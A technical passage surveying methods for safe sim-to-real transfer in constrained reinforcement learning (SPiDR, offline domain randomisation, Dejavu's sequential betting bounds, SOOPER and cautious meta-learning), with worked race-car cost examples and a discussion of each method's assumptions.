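In the hazard task, SPiDR cut the cost by more than two thirds compared with ordinary domain randomisation, but earned about half the reward. Its cost was still slightly over the limit, though the overrun of 1.2 was smaller than the reported spread of ±1.65, so it is not clear evidence of a failure. Ordinary domain randomisation had a higher cost than training on a single simulator. In the driving task, SPiDR met the limit, and the rewards varied too much for a firm comparison.

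Han and Feng's results show a larger loss of performance than As and colleagues reported. Han and Feng's method stayed within both limits and obtained more reward than SPiDR in both tasks, but it adjusts how conservative it is using data from the system it is deployed on.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, tested SPiDR on three more simulated tasks with 20 random seeds. They deliberately made the training simulators less dangerous than the target systems. SPiDR stayed safe in all three tasks but earned less reward than their own method, which tests each new policy against data from the target system before using it. However, they had to tune SPiDR's penalty separately for each target system. A suitable λ therefore existed for every task, but the results don't show that engineers could have found it before the first run.

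They also object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the particular policy it produces. This is only partly fair, because the theorem covers any individual policy that meets the penalised limit, however it was trained. Engineers can check in simulation whether a policy meets that limit, but not whether the penalty is large enough for their particular machine.

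## Using real-world data before and after deployment

The more the real machine differs from the simulators, the larger the safety margin a policy needs, and simulation alone cannot measure that difference. Engineers can tune SPiDR's penalty in trials on the robot, but every trial runs a policy not yet known to be safe. They can reduce the margin with less risk by using existing records or new data from a policy already known to be safe.

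### Fitting the training distribution to records

*Offline domain randomisation* uses records of the real machine to choose the training distribution μ before policy training begins. Each record consists of a state, an action and the next state. For any proposed μ, the program calculates how probable each recorded next state would be in a simulator with a setting drawn from μ. It then chooses the μ that makes the records as a whole most probable:

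maximise Σ log Eμ[ Pξ(s′ | s, a) ],

where the sum covers all the records and Pξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of next state s′ in the simulator with setting ξ.

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, let μ be a normal distribution with an adjustable mean and spread. They prove that as the number of independent records grows, the fitted mean converges to the real machine's setting and the fitted spread shrinks to zero. The theorem does not give the number of records needed for a particular accuracy.

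The race car has cost 10 + 20(ξ − 0.5), a budget of 10 and a real throttle of 0.6, so a narrow distribution around 0.6 gives an average cost of 12. Training then cuts the cost to 10 on the real car as well as in simulation, which widening the range around 0.5 did not do. But if the fitted mean is 0.58, the average is 11.6 and the real cost after retraining is about 10.3. Fitting therefore allows a smaller margin, but some margin is still needed because the car otherwise goes over budget whenever the estimate is too low.

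The theorem assumes that some setting reproduces the real machine exactly, so it does not cover structural mismatch. The records must also be varied enough to rule out every other distribution. If they contain only gentle driving, every recorded turn fits a bicycle model, and more such records make the fit more precise without showing that the car skids in fast corners.

Another assumption is that every recorded step has a positive probability under every distribution considered. A noiseless bicycle model cannot produce a skid, so a single recorded skid violates this assumption. If the simulators include some noise, the missing physics can instead show up as a wide spread in the fitted distribution. For example, slow turns may match a short car and fast turns a long one. The best fit then covers both lengths, because the formula averages over settings separately for each record. If the spread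 stays large despite plentiful and varied data, engineers have reason to suspect that the simulators lack some physics.

### Testing a policy before it acts

Fitting μ improves the simulators but does not check the policy trained in them. Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess compared with SPiDR, estimates a new policy's real-world cost from runs of an older, safe policy.

1. The engineers train a candidate in simulation, starting from the policy now in use, and then freeze it. Training discourages large departures from the current policy.
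2. The current policy runs on the real machine, and the program records its states, actions and costs.
3. The program reweights the recorded costs to estimate what the candidate would have cost.
4. It computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost.
5. If the bound is within budget, the candidate replaces the current policy. Otherwise the program records more runs, and rejects the candidate if it reaches a fixed maximum or if success looks unlikely. It can test the next candidate on the same records.

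The reweighting uses *importance weights*. An action's weight is the candidate policy's probability of choosing it divided by the current policy's probability of choosing it. For a cost at step t, the program multiplies together the weights of all actions up to t.

Suppose the race car chooses twice per run whether to drive fast or slow. The current policy chooses fast with probability 0.2 each time, and the candidate policy with probability 0.4. A fast action then has a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and a slow one has a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Driving fast at the first step adds 1 to the run's cost, and driving fast at both steps causes a crash, which adds another 10. Costs are not discounted.

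| Recorded actions | Probability under the current policy | Recorded cost | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 0.04 | 1 + 10 | 2 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 42 |
| Fast, slow | 0.16 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Slow, fast | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow, slow | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The average weighted cost is 0.04 × 42 + 0.16 × 2 = 2. The candidate's true expected cost is also 2, because it drives fast first in 40 per cent of runs and crashes in 16 per cent. The current policy's expected cost is 0.6.

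This works without a model of the car. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the car's response probabilities. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio. The recorded costs already include the effects of any skids by the real car.

A small sample can still make the estimate far too low, because there is a 44 per cent chance that 20 recorded runs include no crash. The program therefore needs a confidence bound that allows for repeated checks. An ordinary 95 per cent bound is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If engineers check it after every batch and stop at the first pass, each check adds another chance of passing by mistake.

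Dejavu avoids this with a betting argument. Scale the weighted costs so that each run's value Y lies between 0 and 1, and let m be the budget on the same scale. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate is within budget. After each run, the capital is multiplied by

1 + b(m − Y),

where b is a stake chosen before the run. If the candidate's true average exceeds m, the gambler loses on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The program accepts the candidate when the capital reaches 1/α, so with α = 0.05 it needs a twentyfold gain. The word "ever" is what allows it to check as often as it likes.

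### Sharing the allowed error over all future tests

If every test had a 5 per cent chance of accepting an unsafe policy, an error would become likely over a long series. Tangri and Calliess therefore fix a total allowance for error and divide it among the tests. Tests on the first policy's data get half, those on the second's a sixth, those on the third's a twelfth, and so on, in fractions that add up to 1. With a total of 7.5 per cent, the first three shares are 3.75, 1.25 and 0.625 per cent.

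When a candidate policy passes, its test's error allowance carries over to the next policy's tests. If the candidate is safe, the test made no error and the allowance is still available, and if it is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed. The program must set the allowances for all tests on the same data before collecting those data, because the results affect which tests take place.

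The chance that at least one deployed policy is unsafe is then at most 7.5 per cent plus the chance that the starting policy was unsafe. "Unsafe" here describes a policy's expected cost, not its individual runs.

### What a better simulator saves

Candidates come from the simulator, but the bound does not depend on it, so a poor simulator makes candidates harder to accept without weakening the guarantee. Suppose the budget is 10 and training holds the simulated cost to 8. If the simulator underestimates the cost by 0.5, the candidate's real cost is 8.5, which is 1.5 below budget. If it underestimates by 1.5, the candidate is only 0.5 below. Under the bounds that Tangri and Calliess derive, a test needs roughly three to nine times as much data when this gap shrinks to a third. If the simulator underestimates by more than 2, the candidate is unsafe and should fail however much data the program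 collects.

Pessimistic training can still help, since a candidate well below budget passes sooner. Engineers could use SPiDR to produce the candidates. A penalty that is too small would then usually mean collecting more data instead of causing a violation.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on the same three simulated tasks as SPiDR.

| Task | Budget | Main differences in the test system | Average steps recorded on the test system | Average weight after capping |
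|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running below a speed limit | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger, damping up to 20% lower | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| Reaching a goal among 16 hazards | 8 | Motors 10–30% stronger, commands one step late | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| Crossing an icy grid | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Dejavu kept within its allowance for unsafe policies in every task. It earned more reward than an earlier testing method, high-confidence policy improvement, which was safe but hardly improved on the starting policy. A method that learned directly on the test system earned the most reward but often exceeded the allowance. The 20 seeds per task are too few to check a 10 per cent total allowance closely, because a method with a true failure rate of 20 per cent would still appear to meet it, with two failures or fewer, about one time in five.

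The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. At 50 steps per second, 9.57 million steps would take about 53 hours. In the running task, a weighted cost could reach about 272, while the budget is 5. Even a candidate with no recorded cost would therefore need more than 400 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. SPiDR needed data from the test system only for tuning.

### The assumptions behind the test

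Dejavu needs a safe policy to start from. Engineers can verify that policy with the same kind of bound, but only by running it. In the running and hazard tasks, Tangri and Calliess trained the starting policy in simulation with limits of 0.5 and 1 respectively, a tenth and an eighth of the real budgets. They chose these limits by testing at the worst corner of the range they drew the test systems from. The policy's safety therefore depended on a large margin and on knowledge of the target system that engineers may not have.

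The current policy must also sometimes choose each action that the candidate might choose. If it always brakes before a corner, its data provide no evidence about taking the corner at full speed. The current policy therefore needs some randomness, and it has to be safe with that randomness included.

The theorem also assumes a known upper limit on the product of the weights, which can grow quickly. If the candidate is 1 per cent more likely than the current policy to choose each of 100 recorded actions, the product is about 2.7, which was the cap in the experiments. The program cuts larger products down to the cap, which lowers the estimated cost and can make the candidate look safer than it is.

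Without the cap, the average weight would be 1, so the average of 0.80 in the running task means that the assumption failed there. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the capping could hide a cost of up to 20, four times the budget. The policies stayed safe in practice, but the theorem alone does not explain why. Keeping candidates closer to the current policy would reduce the problem but slow improvement.

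Finally, the runs must be independent and the real machine's dynamics must not change. If the tyres wear down or the floor becomes wet, old records no longer match how the car behaves. Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics and continuous operation without resets as open problems.

### Learning on the machine with a cautious policy in reserve

Dejavu never lets a candidate act before it passes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) proposes SOOPER, which instead tries new behaviour on the real machine and switches to a cautious policy, the *prior*, when it risks exceeding the budget. Engineers can train the prior in simulation or from existing records.

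At each step the program makes a pessimistic prediction of the future cost if the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the prior, and adds the cost so far. If the total is below budget, the machine takes the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the prior.

Suppose the budget is 10, the race car has already incurred a cost of 4, and the program predicts a further cost of 3 after a fast turn. Without discounting, an uncertainty penalty of 4 brings the total to 11, so the prior takes over. If later data reduce the penalty to 2, the total is 9 and the car may make the turn.

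SOOPER's penalty comes from disagreement among neural networks that predict the next state. SOOPER retrains these networks on data from the real car after every run, whereas SPiDR's simulators stay fixed. The disagreement should therefore shrink where the car has driven, so the prior has to intervene less often.

The exploring policy trains inside this learned model. A simulated run ends when the prior would take over, and the policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. The policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can earn more by staying within the limit. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will later let it do more without triggering the switch.

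Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every run during learning. They also prove that the average reward lost per run, compared with the best safe policy, tends to zero as the number of runs grows. The proofs assume smooth dynamics with known limits on how fast they change, and uncertainty estimates that cover the real system.

In five simulated tasks with mismatched dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did so. It also met the limit when the policy's only input was camera images, and when the prior came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

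The researchers then let it learn on a real race car, again with a goal and three obstacles. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the final reward was roughly twice that of the prior. This is the most direct evidence that real data can recover performance lost to caution without a period of unsafe learning, although it comes from one car.

SOOPER still relies on pessimism in two places. First, the prior must meet the budget in every system that the engineers consider possible at the start, so they need a method such as worst-case training or SPiDR to produce it. Second, the switching rule depends on the uncertainty penalty, which, as in SPiDR, does not account for errors that all the models share. The switch may therefore come too late in a corner the car has never taken fast. More driving can correct such an error, but the car may have to make the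 dangerous turn first.

### Adjusting caution as evidence accumulates

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, use simulation to prepare a set of policies, each nearly optimal for one representative system, and one policy that is safe in all of these systems. Before each run on the real system, the program chooses at random between the safe policy and the most promising specialised one. It starts with the safe policy alone, uses the specialised one more often as results match the predictions for it, and discards it if they do not.

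If the safe policy costs 4, the budget is 10 and an untested policy could cost at most 100, the program can use the untested policy in one run out of 16 and keep the expected cost to at most 10, although any run with the untested policy could cost 100.

The guarantee assumes that the real system comes from the training distribution and that one policy is safe by some margin across the whole family. A wider range makes such a policy harder to find. It also increases the number of representative systems, and the amount of real data needed grows in proportion. So far the experiments cover only a 7 × 7 grid world.

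Han and Feng's method adjusts its level of caution during operation. Like a policy with memory, it infers from recent steps which kind of system it controls. It also predicts a distribution of future costs. At first it evaluates actions by the upper part of that distribution, and it includes more of the lower part as the inference improves.

The average test cost was 8.9 in the hazard task, where the limit was 10, and 16.8 in the driving task, where the limit was 20. In the hazard task, a version that started without the extra caution exceeded the limit at first, then fell back below it as data accumulated.

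The proof requires that the extra caution reduce cost by at least as much as the wrong inference increases it. The guarantee that a suitable level of caution exists applies only after some minimum amount of real data has been collected, so it does not cover the first steps. The researchers set the starting level of caution using simulations. The theory also assumes that the real system lies within the training distribution and does not change.

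### A new machine with no records and no safe policy

Suppose engineers have built the first car of a new type. They have no records for fitting μ, no runs from an existing policy for testing a candidate, and only simulators for training a prior. None of these methods can then show from real data that the first run is safe.

The engineers could collect records by driving the race car slowly or manually. This is sensible because a slow collision has little kinetic energy, but it relies on a judgement that slow driving is safe. Some machines also have no equally gentle mode, such as a drone, which has to fly before it can supply any data about flight.

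Repeated trials can verify a first policy only by exposing the machine to the risk being tested. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of an accident is below 1 per cent per run, engineers need 299 runs without an accident. If the true chance is exactly 1 per cent, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one accident during those runs. When a single accident is unacceptable, engineers have to justify the first run with a margin set in advance and independent reasons to believe that the simulators' error is smaller than that margin.
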